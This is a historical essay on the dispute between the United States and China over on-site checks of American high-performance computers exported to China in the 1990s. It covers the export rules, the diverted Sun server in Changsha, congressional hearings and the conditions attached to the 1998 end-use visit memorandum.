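# Chinese resistance to US on-site checks of exported high-performance computers

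## The computers, the US law and the on-site check

In the 1990s American companies sold powerful computers to civilian buyers in China, and the US government wanted its officials to visit the machines to check that the Chinese military had not obtained them. China refused these visits until June 1998. It then allowed them under conditions that left almost every machine unchecked in the first year, and the two governments did not agree on new procedures until 2004. The dispute is an early case of one major power trying to track computers inside a rival's territory, a problem that has returned with AI chips.

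### What counted as a high-performance computer

In the US export rules of the late 1990s, a high-performance computer (HPC) was any computer rated above 2,000 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. MTOPS measured a machine's theoretical speed, which did not predict how quickly it would finish any particular job. A desktop PC with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip came to about 408 MTOPS, a fifth of the threshold. That comparison comes from *Export Controls* (1998), in which the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, reviewed the government's decision to relax its computer controls. About 85 percent of the HPCs that US firms exported between January 1996 and September 1997 fell between 2,000 and 5,000 MTOPS. Companies typically used computers of this class as servers for databases, billing and engineering design.

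The threshold quickly became outdated. The US Commerce Department, which licenses exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, had set it at 195 MTOPS in 1992 and raised it to 1,500 in 1994 (McLoughlin and Fergusson, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, 2006). By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, faster than some servers that Washington had wanted to track in 1998.

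The United States worried about military use of the computers, above all for nuclear weapons. A state that has stopped nuclear testing can simulate explosions instead, provided it has data from past tests to check the simulations against. China had tested, but Russia had tested far more and had less to gain, while a newcomer to nuclear weapons could design a crude bomb on personal computers. The Energy Department therefore concluded in June 1998 that HPCs "would have the greatest potential impact on the Chinese nuclear program", particularly under a ban on testing. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a companion report on the security risks, includes that finding and lists other feared uses in code-breaking, conventional weapons and the running of military operations. The evidence for these other uses was thin. Officials could not tell GAO how particular countries would use HPCs to develop missiles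 or conventional arms, and Defense Department officials conceded that nobody had made a threat assessment before the government decided in 1995 to loosen the controls. The Commerce Department thought the danger was overstated and argued that computers were not a "choke point" for military production. But the Defense Department's list of critical technologies included high-performance computing as an enabling technology for modern warfare.

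### The 1996 rules

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers by risk. Buyers in Tier 1, mostly Western Europe and Japan, needed no license for computers of any speed. Tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea, faced a virtual embargo. China was in Tier 3, a group of 50 countries that also included Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. The United States restricted computer exports to these countries for military reasons or to prevent proliferation, the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and of missiles. For Tier 3, the need for a license depended on the computer's speed and the buyer.

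| Speed of the computer | Civilian buyer | Military or proliferation-related buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,000 MTOPS | No license | No license in general |
| 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS | No license | License |
| Above 7,000 MTOPS | License | License |

The 7,000 figure rested largely on a Stanford University study that Commerce and the Defense Department had commissioned. The study argued that machines of that speed would be too common by 1997 to control. GAO found no empirical evidence behind the claim.

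Most of the trouble came from the middle row of the table, computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS. For these, the exporter decided whether the buyer was civilian, and so whether to seek government approval. Exporters could hardly know which Chinese universities or telephone companies also worked for the army, as some officials and people in the industry told GAO. One manufacturer named a single reseller to the government as the end user, although it sold through several resellers to customers it could not identify. Another listed "resale" as the purpose of several computers. The government also reviewed far fewer sales in advance. Commerce approved 395 HPC licenses in fiscal 1995 and 42 in fiscal 1997, while HPC exports rose steeply.

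Two cases brought the matter to Congress. In the first, seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. In the second, US officials discovered a Sun Microsystems computer at a Chinese army weapons research institute in Changsha. A Hong Kong distributor had reportedly sold it there without a license, and it went back to the United States in November 1997.

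### What Congress required

That same month Congress took part of the decision away from exporters. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 1998 became law on 18 November 1997. Under section 1211, anyone who planned to ship a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to Tier 3 had to notify Commerce first. Commerce passed the notice within 24 hours to the Defense, Energy and State Departments and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and if any of the five objected in writing within ten days, the exporter needed a license. Section 1213 required the Secretary of Commerce to conduct a post-shipment verification (PSV) of every computer above 2,000 MTOPS exported to Tier 3 from the day the act became law, with or without a license. A PSV is a visit to confirm that the item is where it should be and, as far as possible, that the buyer uses it as declared. The Secretary had to explain in detail,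 in an annual report to Congress, each PSV that Commerce failed to conduct.

Congress did not allow Commerce to check only a sample, and it made no exception for countries that refused visits. The President could not solve the problem by moving China to a lower tier, because the act barred such a move for any nuclear-weapon state outside NATO. The workload was also new. In the three calendar years before GAO's 1998 review, US embassy officials had conducted 20 PSVs of computers, and teams from Washington had made another 19 visits in 1997.

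The administration had objected beforehand, mostly to the notices. Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, warned in October that the ten-day procedure "could create a bureaucratic logjam". The Wisconsin Project, a research group that campaigns against proliferation, countered in *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* with testimony from a Commerce official, William Reinsch, that companies were exporting only about two such computers a week. Both were partly right. Between February 1998 and March 1999 exporters sent in 938 notices, or about sixteen a week, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999). The agencies let 828 of the sales go ahead without a license and objected to 101.

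The objections also show how hard it had been for exporters to judge whether a buyer was civilian. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency raised 59 of the objections. Of these, 39 were about China, including 29 about telecommunications buyers. A manufacturer could reasonably have taken a telephone company for a civilian customer, but the agency's officials thought these firms had close ties with the Chinese military.

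Congress at first fixed the PSV threshold at 2,000 MTOPS, and it stayed there even if the President raised the speed at which exporters had to give notice. Commerce therefore had to keep visiting machines that were quickly becoming ordinary. In October 1999 Congress tied the two thresholds together so that the PSV threshold could rise too.

### How a check worked

If an American firm sold a 4,000-MTOPS server to an airline in a Tier 3 country, officers of the US Foreign Commercial Service from the nearest embassy might make the on-site check. Otherwise the visitors came from Washington, usually two agents of the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, on a trip of two or three weeks through one or more countries. On the same trip they might also make pre-license checks, which are visits before export to confirm that a buyer is genuine and suitable.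 "End-use check" covers visits both before and after export, and US-China texts use "end-use visit" for the same thing.

At the airline, the officials first find the computer and check its serial number against the exporter's papers. If they can, they also find out whether anyone has upgraded it. Some HPCs accepted extra processor boards without the maker's help, so a buyer could in theory import a machine below a license threshold and later upgrade it past the threshold. GAO asked US agencies for cases in which a country of concern had done this, and they provided none. If the airline has sold the server, the officials record the new address, telephone and fax numbers, and a contact name.

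They then ask what the computer does and compare the answer with the purpose declared at export. They ask who has remote access to it and why, since someone at a weapons institute could use a network to run programs on a server in an airline's basement. Commerce also wanted to know whether the machine was in a secure area, and whether the security seemed too strict for a commercial site, as heavy guarding would be for a booking system. Finally, they look for signs that a military organization owns or operates the site, or that its occupants are involved in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

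A favorable rating meant that an official had seen the computer on site and found nothing inconsistent with the license, or with the rule that allowed export without one. An unfavorable rating meant that the actual use differed from the declared use, which BXA could then investigate. Commerce later added two ratings, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2004). A check was "inconclusive" when officials could not complete it, for instance because someone had turned them away, and "limited" when they could not account for the whole shipment. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) lists the current categories as favorable, unfavorable and unverified, the last of which covers refused access and buyers whom officials cannot find.

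Agents sometimes rated a check favorable without seeing the goods, despite what the definition suggests. GAO reviewed 428 PSVs of sensitive goods of all kinds in eight countries from fiscal 2000 to 2002 and found 62 such cases. Sometimes the goods were portable and out in the field, or the buyer had built them into something else. Commerce's guidelines required a visit to the company but only strongly recommended a physical inspection of the goods.

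Even a properly conducted visit can confirm a computer's location far more reliably than its use. Officials at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that a user can easily conceal a computer's real purpose. They said that discovering it would be very expensive and intrusive, and would require experts with access to the machine's internal data.

Commerce could impose stronger checks as a condition of a license. It could require the buyer to keep computer logs for inspection, accept short-notice visits from officials who would review the programs on the machine, or allow remote electronic monitoring. Its officials told GAO that they might have reviewed logs in the past but no longer did, and that they had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They regarded all this as the exporter's job. Such conditions could apply only to licensed machines, and exporters had shipped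 nearly 96 percent of HPCs without a license in the two years before GAO's review.

### Why the host government had to agree

A Commerce special agent can make arrests and execute warrants in the United States but has no such powers abroad and, as GAO notes, cannot conduct an investigation there while carrying out a PSV. The agent needs the company to allow the visit and the host government not to forbid it.

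Governments differed in what they allowed. Russia did not ask for notice of PSVs, though some state bodies wanted to approve visits in advance. Hong Kong let US officials check whatever they liked, while India turned them away from some sites until 2003. The United Kingdom, Germany and France did not admit US officials for PSVs, but did the checks themselves and sent Washington the results. So China was not alone in keeping American inspectors out, and a state can object to foreign officials on its soil without having anything to hide. But the European arrangement works only if Washington trusts the host government's report, and in China Washington wanted to check how close state firms were to the army.

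The act of 1997 did not close this gap. It required the Secretary of Commerce to verify exported HPCs, but the Secretary had no power to do so in China, and the act did not make access a condition of sale. If no agency objected within the ten days, an exporter could lawfully ship an HPC to a civilian buyer in China, whether or not anyone would ever be able to inspect it.

A visit in China needed permission from the Ministry of Foreign Trade and Economic Cooperation (MOFTEC), which became the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) in 2003. Its American counterpart in these dealings was BXA, which has been called the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) since 2002.

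## Before June 1998: China refuses visits while exports grow

American officials had been asking to make post-shipment visits in China since the early 1980s, and Beijing had refused on grounds of national sovereignty. The requests began when the United States and its allies in COCOM, the Cold War committee that coordinated Western export controls, promised to relax their restrictions on technology for China. US delegations told China that imports from America would need certificates and other means of verification. From 1985, China's trade ministry issued import certificates with statements naming the importer and the declared use, about 1,000 a year at first and about 8,000 by the mid-1990s, according to Cupitt and Murayama (1999), in *Export Controls in the People's Republic of China 1998*. The United States had no regular way to check these statements on site after delivery.

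Barbara Franklin, Secretary of Commerce under the first President Bush, signed a memorandum with Chinese officials on post-shipment verification. Talks on how to conduct the visits then deadlocked, and the two governments never carried out the memorandum. Cupitt and Murayama date it to 1991, though Franklin did not take office until 1992.

### The objection to American inspectors

Cupitt and Murayama interviewed officials, business leaders and policy experts in Beijing and Shanghai before and after China changed course in June 1998. They concluded that PSVs offended Chinese norms about sovereignty and foreign intervention, and ran into "a reservoir of distrust on security issues". These norms reflected China's experience in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when foreigners ran its customs service and foreign courts operated on its soil.

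China accepted some foreign inspectors. It cooperated closely with the International Atomic Energy Agency and with the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which had made nine routine inspections in China by 1998, four of them at commercial enterprises. China had joined both organizations and accepted the treaties under which they carried out inspections. US checks on exported computers, however, rested on US law alone. The US government decided which countries had to admit its officials, those officials reported only to the US government, and the arrangement gave Chinese officials no matching right in the United States.

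Nearly all the officials and scholars whom Cupitt and Murayama consulted preferred treaty-based export controls to those of informal groups of supplier states, which they thought discriminated against China. Some did not trust American judgments about which buyers were dangerous, especially when US officials offered little evidence. When China itself exported sensitive chemicals or nuclear goods, it required assurances from the buyer's government but did not ask to make on-site checks. One official said that for nuclear exports, China relied on "trust" more than on verification.

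This position is coherent but less persuasive when a buyer agrees to a visit as a term of the sale, because the buyer can decline the computer. The objection would also have kept Americans away from companies with military ties, so the refusal alone is not enough to determine how much each motive counted.

Beijing allowed some exceptions. US embassy staff could make pre-license checks, sometimes including site visits, if the Chinese authorities gave permission. Some Chinese companies also reached private understandings about end use that satisfied foreign governments, including the US government. A Japanese firm reached one with its Chinese joint-venture partner by presenting export controls as company policy, without involving the Japanese government.

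China made a larger exception for space launches. Under an agreement between the two governments, US Defense Department monitors were present at the launch sites when Chinese rockets carried American-made satellites. William Reinsch, the Under Secretary of Commerce who headed BXA, described these safeguards to Congress in April 1998 (*Commerce Under Sec. Reinsch on China Export Controls*). Most of the satellites belonged to American or third-country firms, so the monitors were guarding foreign property for the length of a launch. A PSV was harder for Beijing to accept because it meant examining a Chinese institution's own equipment. China also had to accept the safeguards to get the launch business it wanted, while a civilian buyer of an HPC faced no such condition.

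### What the refusal cost China

The House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers* (1999) argued that refusing visits had cost China little, since the United States had continued to approve exports and the number had grown. The committee, usually called the Cox Committee after its chairman, Christopher Cox, was investigating transfers of American technology to China. It supported the claim with these counts of HPCs:

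| Period | HPCs | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 23 | Exports without a license |
| 1997 | 123 | Exports without a license |
| January to September 1998 | 434 | Exporters' notices of planned sales |
| 1994 to 1998 | 23 | Machines licensed for export |

The committee added the four figures and wrote that China "may have received" 603 American HPCs since 1996. Only the first two rows, totaling 146 machines, count deliveries. Another 434 are sales that companies told Commerce they intended to make. The rest are machines licensed for export, which companies may not have shipped, and some of the licenses may date from before 1996. About three quarters of the 603 computers had therefore not necessarily reached China. The official count of HPCs exported there in the new law's first year, starting in November 1997, was only 191.

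The committee also wrote that nine times as many HPCs had gone to China in one-ninth of the time, which greatly overstates the growth. It compared nine months of planned sales with almost six years of licensed sales to China and Hong Kong, and left out the unlicensed exports of 1996 and 1997.

Even so, deliveries rose more than fivefold from 1996 to 1997, while China was refusing all visits. Most of the machines were at the slow end of the controlled range. The committee listed 502 that exporters had reported for the year to September 1998, apparently including planned sales, and 388 of them ran below 4,000 MTOPS. Chinese civilian buyers could obtain such computers without a license, so Commerce could not withhold one when Beijing refused a visit. For these sales, the committee was right that China lost almost nothing by refusing.

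It is harder to say that sales requiring a license grew while China refused visits. In June 1997 Reinsch told the Senate that Commerce had approved no HPC above 7,000 MTOPS for China under the 1996 policy. The first two approvals above 10,000 MTOPS came in 1998. According to the House Select Committee, Commerce also rejected 100 applications to export HPCs to China between January 1992 and September 1997, worth $11.8 million in total, or about $118,000 each. The committee did not connect the rejections with China's refusal of visits.

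Uncertainty about buyers did hinder some exports. In 1997 Commerce took an average of 54 days to process a license application for China, compared with 29 for all countries, and approved 80 percent, a lower share than for most countries, including Russia. Reinsch gave insufficient information as one reason for both the delays and the refusals. These figures cover all civilian technology with military uses, so the effect on computers alone is unclear. Visits would also have provided only some of the missing information.

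In May 1991 President Bush decided to deny China licenses for high-performance computers because of missile exports to Pakistan. The United States took no comparable step when China refused on-site visits.

### The Sun computer in Changsha

The case that best shows how the United States managed without visits began in Hong Kong on 26 December 1996, when Automated Systems, a reseller for Sun Microsystems, sold a server to a parallel computing laboratory under the Chinese Academy of Sciences. BIS's *Settlement Agreement* with the reseller identifies the machine as a Sun E5000 of about 2,700 MTOPS. A computer of that speed needed a license only if the buyer was military or involved in weapons proliferation.

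Before delivery, the server was resold to the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology in Hunan province, and it went directly there in March 1997. In June the reseller told Sun that it had understood the institute to be a civilian college in "Wuhan Province", under the Ministry of Education. No such province exists; Wuhan is the capital of Hubei, just north of Hunan. The reseller advised Sun to ask the institute for more details.

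Frank Deliberti, a senior export enforcement official at Commerce, learned of the sale and asked the US embassy in Beijing about the institute. He passed the answer to Sun, which then began trying to get its computer back.

Meanwhile, the embassy's commercial officer asked contacts at MOFTEC, who denied that the institute had any affiliation with the military. The ministry later telephoned to say that the real buyer was the Yuanwang Corporation and that Sun had known of that company's military ties. Yuanwang reportedly belonged to the state commission for defense science and industry. MOFTEC added that the end-use statements given to Sun were fictitious and that the Changsha institute did not exist.

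The ministry also maintained that the Chinese government would not help recover the computer and had merely helped two private parties clear up a misunderstanding. The server returned to the United States on 6 November 1997, according to the House Select Committee, the source of most of these details. Cupitt and Murayama put the return in September and list it among China's own steps toward nonproliferation, which gives Beijing more credit than the ministry had claimed.

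US officials located a diverted computer, learned that the buyer was military and saw the machine returned to the United States, without having a right of inspection. They relied on embassy inquiries, a telephone call from a Chinese ministry and the manufacturer's willingness to act. None of the parties they relied on was dependable. The reseller described the buyer falsely, and MOFTEC changed its account of the military connection. MOFTEC's second account was probably wrong about the institute too, since BIS later identified the institute as the recipient and described its courses in missile and rocket technology.

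The American government depended on Sun to undo the sale, and later charged two of Sun's subsidiaries with conspiring in it. BXA charged the Hong Kong subsidiary with conspiring from December 1996 to June 1997 to export the server to a military buyer without a license, and made the same charge against the China subsidiary in a letter. The companies settled in 2003. FreightWaves' *Sun Microsystems reaches settlement on export violations* reported that Sun and its affiliates paid $291,000 over this sale and others, including one to a military customer in Egypt, and that the reseller paid $22,000. The two subsidiaries also had to stop dealing with the Changsha institute for a year.

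In this case, officials conducting a PSV would have found no computer at the laboratory named in the original sale. Without one, the server stayed in Changsha for at least half a year, and its return could not show what the institute had used it for.

### The argument over selling without visits

On 11 June 1997, while the Changsha affair was still unfolding, Reinsch defended the administration's policy before a Senate subcommittee. He appeared with Mitchel Wallerstein, the Defense Department official responsible for countering proliferation. Commerce then knew of 46 HPCs sold to China, or 47 with a late report. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Proliferation and U.S. Export Controls* (1997) records that the chairman, Thad Cochran, asked how Reinsch could be sure there were no more. Reinsch replied that the number came from the companies' sales records. He said a company could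 have forgotten a sale or lied about one, but that enforcement agents tested what the companies told them.

Senator Richard Durbin asked how anyone could tell, a year after delivery, whether a computer was still in place and being used as declared. Reinsch replied that powerful computers needed regular service, parts and upgrades, so manufacturers usually stayed in touch with their customers, knew whether the machine was there and had "a pretty good idea of how it is being used". Commerce could request the manufacturers' records. He said there was no evidence that any of the computers had helped China's nuclear weapons program, and that, based on the kind of buyer, officials had a very high level of confidence about all but two.

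Service contracts give a manufacturer a reason to return to a site without requiring a foreign government to admit a US official. But these visits work as checks only if the manufacturer wants to know who is using the computer and for what, and reports what it learns. In the month Reinsch testified, Sun's reseller was telling Sun that a missile school was a civilian college. Reinsch told the subcommittee that three sales were under investigation, two in Russia and one to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but the Changsha sale was not among them.

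Durbin then asked whether the United States should ban sales of such technology to countries that refused verification. Reinsch said this would not work for computers, because processors were on sale everywhere and a buyer could add them to an existing machine or link many small computers together. He said 40 Pentium chips already came to 6,000 or 7,000 MTOPS, and that complete control would mean licensing individual PCs. He added that if he were the Chinese, he would set up a front company in America, do the calculations there and send the results home.

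Critics thought Reinsch was exaggerating. Stephen Bryen, who had run the Defense Department's technology security office in the 1980s, testified at the same hearing that nobody could yet turn a collection of PCs into a supercomputer. If that were possible, he said, China would not be paying for million-dollar machines. GAO had found that only the United States and Japan made computers above 3,500 MTOPS, and Reinsch conceded that he could not show otherwise.

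Other evidence falls between the two positions. The House Select Committee cites an assessment by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that advises the Pentagon. According to the assessment, a determined user could link weaker machines to approximate a 20,000-MTOPS computer for some problems after six months to a year of work, but the result would be awkward to use and commercially uncompetitive. In 1997 China unveiled its own 10,000-MTOPS machine, built with Western processors, though it could not mass-produce such computers at a reasonable cost. A ban would therefore probably have hurt Chinese banks and telephone companies, which wanted ordinary servers with manufacturer support, more than a weapons laboratory with time and money to spend. It might still have given Washington leverage, because American firms dominated the Chinese market.

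Bryen wanted to bring back individual licenses for all HPCs. He argued that licensing 47 sales would hardly strain the government, and that as far as he knew, no supercomputer had fallen into the wrong hands under the old rules. Licensing would have let Commerce hold back a computer until it was satisfied about the buyer or until Beijing agreed to a visit. Wallerstein said that the Defense Department reviewed proposed exports case by case and sometimes recommended conditions, but this review did not cover the unlicensed sales that made up most of the trade.

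The earlier system had not been as tight as Bryen suggested. In December 1996, a Texas company, New World Transtechnology, pleaded guilty to illegally exporting controlled computers to a Chinese nuclear equipment factory in August 1992, when far slower machines needed a license. The computers may not have been supercomputers by Bryen's standard, but they reached the factory despite the license requirement.

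William Schneider, a former Under Secretary of State, proposed that the United States restore checks on end users in China and keep a database of them. He thought BXA had enough staff to do this, since its roughly 300 people handled about 8,000 licenses a year, while fewer than 50 people at the State Department handled 45,000. More staff could have made more pre-license checks where China permitted them. The obstacle to visits after delivery was Beijing's consent, and Schneider did not explain how to obtain it.

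Silicon Graphics sold the Academy of Sciences a machine that performed about six billion operations per second, and defended the sale as "well executed" and exempt from licensing. The Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Missile Site Gets U.S. Supercomputer* objected that the Academy oversaw institutes engaged in missile and nuclear weapons research, and had helped develop the flight computer of a missile able to reach American cities. The Academy advertised that the machine was available to major scientific institutes across China. Bryen concluded that it made little sense to speak of a single end user when Chinese institutions shared computers over networks, some of them closed to outsiders. This was a sound objection to the government's trust in declared buyers, and it also counts against relying on visits, which are a poor way to detect remote use.

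The administration's arguments had changed little by the spring of 1998. Reinsch told the Joint Economic Committee of Congress on 28 April that HPCs had taken on a symbolic importance that their usefulness might not justify. American engineers had built some weapons still in the US arsenal with computers slower than 1,000 MTOPS. US computer companies earned about half their revenue from exports, and several allies no longer treated China as a strategic concern, so the United States was increasingly alone in its restrictions.

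But Congress had meanwhile passed a law requiring Commerce to verify every new HPC in China, and service records would not satisfy it. Reinsch told the committee that Chinese and American officials had met in Washington earlier that month for a seminar on export controls. He called the seminar a good beginning and hoped it would lead to cooperation on "end use visits".

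## June 1998: the summit arrangement and its conditions

In April, Reinsch had hoped for cooperation, and within two months the Commerce Department and MOFTEC agreed on a memorandum about end-use visits. The agreement came in time for Bill Clinton's state visit to China, which began on 25 June 1998. The White House announced the memorandum in Beijing on 27 June, after Clinton met President Jiang Zemin.

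Officials have said little about the talks that produced the memorandum. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry, National Security Advisor Sandy Berger* (1998), Clinton's economic adviser, Gene Sperling, credited Commerce Secretary William Daley. Amanda DeBusk, who ran export enforcement at Commerce, later said in a statement archived by BIS that the memorandum had taken more than fifteen years and several administrations to reach.

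### What the two sides wanted

Commerce needed access because section 1213 obliged it to visit every HPC newly exported to China. Samuel Berger told reporters in Beijing that end-use visits had been "an important issue back in Washington". The American negotiators also sought wider access than the law required. Reinsch told a Senate subcommittee on 16 September 1998 that the Americans had insisted that the arrangement cover any goods they wanted to look at, because "we have other problems with the Chinese besides computers". The hearing was published as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999).

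In *Thought Running Counter to Historical Trend* (1999), the Information Office of the State Council said that China did not regard checks on computer users as a common international practice, but had agreed to them to promote trade with the United States. The White House's *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998) also connected the visits with trade, saying that the agreement on them "will establish a framework for such exports to China". It listed no American concession in return.

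Washington got less than it wanted on larger issues. In March the United States had offered China more launches of American satellites if it joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that restrict missile exports, and ended missile cooperation with Iran. Diamond reports in *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda* that China declined and that Jiang promised at the summit only to "actively study" joining. Sperling told reporters that talks on China's entry into the World Trade Organization had made progress but not enough. Visits to exported goods would require Beijing to give up little compared with concessions on missiles or tariffs, as long as it controlled who came and when.

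### An announcement without a text

Berger told reporters that "a process of visits and inspection" would now verify that exports were at their stated location. Sperling spoke of a framework for inspections. Neither mentioned in his opening statement that the Chinese government would have to approve each visit. Berger's claim was careful in one respect, since it covered only where an export was, not how the buyer used it.

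GAO, whose auditors read the text, described the June 1998 arrangement as a legally non-binding memorandum of understanding between Commerce and MOFTEC. China could therefore refuse a visit without breaking a legal obligation, though the United States could still deny export licenses. Barbara Franklin's earlier memorandum had never led to a visit, so Commerce had reason to judge the new one by how China carried it out.

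The memorandum covered only goods exported from 26 June 1998, the day before the announcement, whereas the US law covered exports from 18 November 1997. Commerce therefore told the House Select Committee in November 1998 that it would make no PSVs of the computers shipped to China in the seven months between those dates. The memorandum also excluded HPCs exported in 1996 and most of 1997, the period of the sales that had alarmed Congress. According to GAO, Chinese authorities excluded earlier exports because of sovereignty concerns. The cut-off has some logic, since buyers who took delivery before that date had never been told to expect foreign officials.

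Neither government published the memorandum. The Clinton administration barred the House committee from describing the terms further in its report, saying that China would object to making them public. GAO's auditors discussed the provisions with BXA's lawyers but printed only a short summary. In September, Senator Thad Cochran was still quoting press reports about the arrangement and had to ask Reinsch whether it permitted visits "anytime, anywhere", although his subcommittee had been following computer exports for more than a year.

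The administration did not report why China would object to publishing the text. Beijing had long refused such visits on principle, and publication would have shown everyone, including other governments that might want the same access, how much it had conceded. Secrecy also helped the White House, which could announce inspections without showing Congress their conditions.

### The five conditions

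The House committee gave the fullest public account of the terms, listing five Chinese conditions. It did not quote the memorandum, and it wrote that China "considers", "insists", "takes the view" and "argues". Some of the conditions may therefore be positions that Chinese officials took when carrying out the memorandum, rather than terms in its text.

China considered American requests for a visit non-binding. Cupitt and Murayama similarly learned that the Chinese side accepted a "suggestion" from the United States. A refusal therefore broke no rule under the 1998 arrangement. If China had had a duty to admit inspectors, a refusal would itself have been a violation, and other governments could have responded before they knew what was inside the building. Commerce could treat a refusal as grounds for suspicion and deny the buyer a license next time, but most HPCs needed no license. The refusal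 might also have an innocent cause, such as an overworked office.

According to Cupitt and Murayama, staff from the Export Control Division of MOFTEC, a Chinese ministry, would carry out the visits and invite US officials to take part. MOFTEC inspectors could check a serial number as well as US officials could, but their ministry also issued the end-use statements that a visit was supposed to test. In the Changsha case, it had at first denied that the buyer had any military affiliation. The US government accepted checks by some European governments because it trusted their reports, but it would not rely on Chinese assurances.

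Officers from the US embassy and consulates could attend a check only if China invited them. Without an invitation, Commerce would have to rely entirely on MOFTEC's account. Reinsch told the Senate subcommittee that officials learned a great deal from their encounters during a visit, beyond whether the goods were present. About 55 of his people were in Washington that week for training in how to check computers, but they could use it only where the host government let them in. The committee's description of this condition did not mention the enforcement agents BXA sent from Washington. GAO found that these agents went to Russia, India, Israel and Egypt in fiscal 1998, but not to China.

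China also claimed the right to decide whether and when a visit took place. Advance notice helps a buyer hide a computer's use more than its location. A company that has sold its machine to a weapons institute must get the one with the right serial number back before the visitors arrive, while a company that runs missile simulations on its own server needs only to stop them for the day. The power to choose among sites is worse for a verifier than advance notice, because Chinese officials could approve visits to banks and refuse visits to research institutes. Good results from the banks would provide no information about the institutes.

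That mattered because the American review before export was also weak at verifying who would use the computers. A November 1998 Defense Department study, quoted by the House committee, acknowledged that the department assumed a buyer was legitimate when it had no information on that buyer. The study added that there was no way to verify that HPCs were not reaching users of concern. A visit could have tested the assumption in individual cases, provided that the United States chose them.

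Finally, China would allow no visit later than six months after the computer arrived. Commerce's rule of thumb elsewhere was to request a visit between four and eight months after confirming delivery, to give the buyer time to install the machine. At least half of that period fell outside the Chinese limit. If Commerce asked at the end of the fourth month, MOFTEC had two months to reply and arrange the visit, so a slow reply could prevent the visit without a refusal.

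A visit within six months could detect a diversion on the way to the buyer, as when the Sun server went straight to Changsha, but not a later resale or upgrade. A buyer who intended to pass a computer on could wait until the six months had passed. American officials also had no way to return to a site if they learned something new about its owner after that.

The committee's list of requirements omits the end-user certificate from the Chinese government, but the lack of one kept Commerce away from nearly all the HPCs exported in the first months of the arrangement. Commerce told the committee that it had not visited most of the computers shipped since 26 June because the sales did "not conform to our arrangement" with China, and GAO explains that these sales lacked the certificate. The computers had been exported without a US license, and no American rule required their exporters to get a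 certificate until Commerce introduced one in early 1999. From then on, Commerce depended on Chinese officials for both the certificate and the visit for each computer. GAO writes in one place that a certificate "facilitates" visits in China and in another that visits require one, so it is unclear whether the memorandum demanded certificates or whether MOFTEC would not act without them.

### The committee's verdict and Commerce's answer

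The House committee concluded that the Chinese conditions "render the agreement useless" and called the terms "wholly inadequate". It reached this judgment early, using information about visits that stopped in November 1998, when Commerce had completed one visit to an HPC and was waiting for another. The committee completed the classified version of its report on 3 January 1999 and released the public version on 25 May, according to *China's Technology Acquisitions* (Kan, 1999).

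On this evidence, the committee predicted that Commerce would never verify HPCs sold without a license to Chinese civilians. These HPCs made up most of the trade. The committee also noted that Reinsch expected a change. He told it that a coming regulation would direct exporters to seek certificates and that China had indicated it was willing to issue them, which would allow Commerce to request more visits. By the time the prediction was made public, the regulation had been in force for more than three months.

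The committee had better grounds for doubting that MOFTEC could handle many requests. The office responsible reportedly had a staff of five, and Reinsch himself had told the Senate in September that the ministry was reorganizing and expected to lose about 47 percent of its staff. Cupitt and Murayama, who talked to Chinese officials, also thought further requests would strain MOFTEC's resources. They expected PSVs to remain difficult in practice even though the two governments seemed to agree on the procedure.

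The committee supported the sale of computers to China for commercial purposes. One of its recommendations, as listed by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, concerned verifying how Chinese buyers used the computers.

Commerce officials described many of the same restrictions but were more hopeful about them. Reinsch told the senators that Americans could not show up at a factory door and say "Surprise", because they needed the Chinese government's permission. He did not find this unreasonable, since the United States would require the same of foreign officials who wanted to make checks on its territory. He also said that Commerce had to make its request within a certain period, and that China then had a certain period to respond and arrange the visit. The House committee reported no deadline for China. A deadline for answering a non-binding request has little force, but it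 would let Commerce record that an answer was late.

By September China had already agreed to visits to check other American goods, and Reinsch said these had gone well. He fully expected China to approve the first computer request too, and by mid-November Commerce had completed that visit or another like it. But he was not satisfied with the terms. He told Cochran that Commerce wanted "to broaden it a bit" and that the matter was on the agenda for Daley's meeting with the Chinese trade minister in late October, but he preferred to explain the details in private.

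Commerce officials gave different accounts of who was in charge during a visit. Reinsch told the Senate that so far the Chinese had "accompanied us". Two months later Iain Baird, a deputy assistant secretary in BXA, told the House committee that MOFTEC conducted the verifications in the presence of the US commercial attaché. Both accounts could describe the same visit, but they differ over who had authority, which matters when the American official asks to see another room.

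### Beijing's reply

On 15 July 1999, the Information Office of China's State Council answered the House committee with *Facts Speak Louder Than Words and Lies Will Collapse by Themselves* (1999). In the chapter on computers, the office wrote that the United States had requested seven visits in the half year after the understanding and that China had arranged six. It added that the American side had never challenged this record, and objected that the House committee had ignored it and accused China of breaking its promises.

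In its account of the arrangement, the committee had instead complained that China had promised too little. The Chinese chapter did not address any of the five conditions.

China's count of six visits and Commerce's report of one completed HPC visit by 12 November 1998 can both be right. The arrangement covered all kinds of high technology, and Reinsch had already spoken of visits to check goods other than computers, so most of the six probably concerned such goods. China was also counting visits it had "arranged", over a period that ran to the end of December. China seems to have approved most of the visits Commerce requested, but Commerce requested few because it thought it futile to ask for visits to computers that had no certificate or had arrived before the arrangement.

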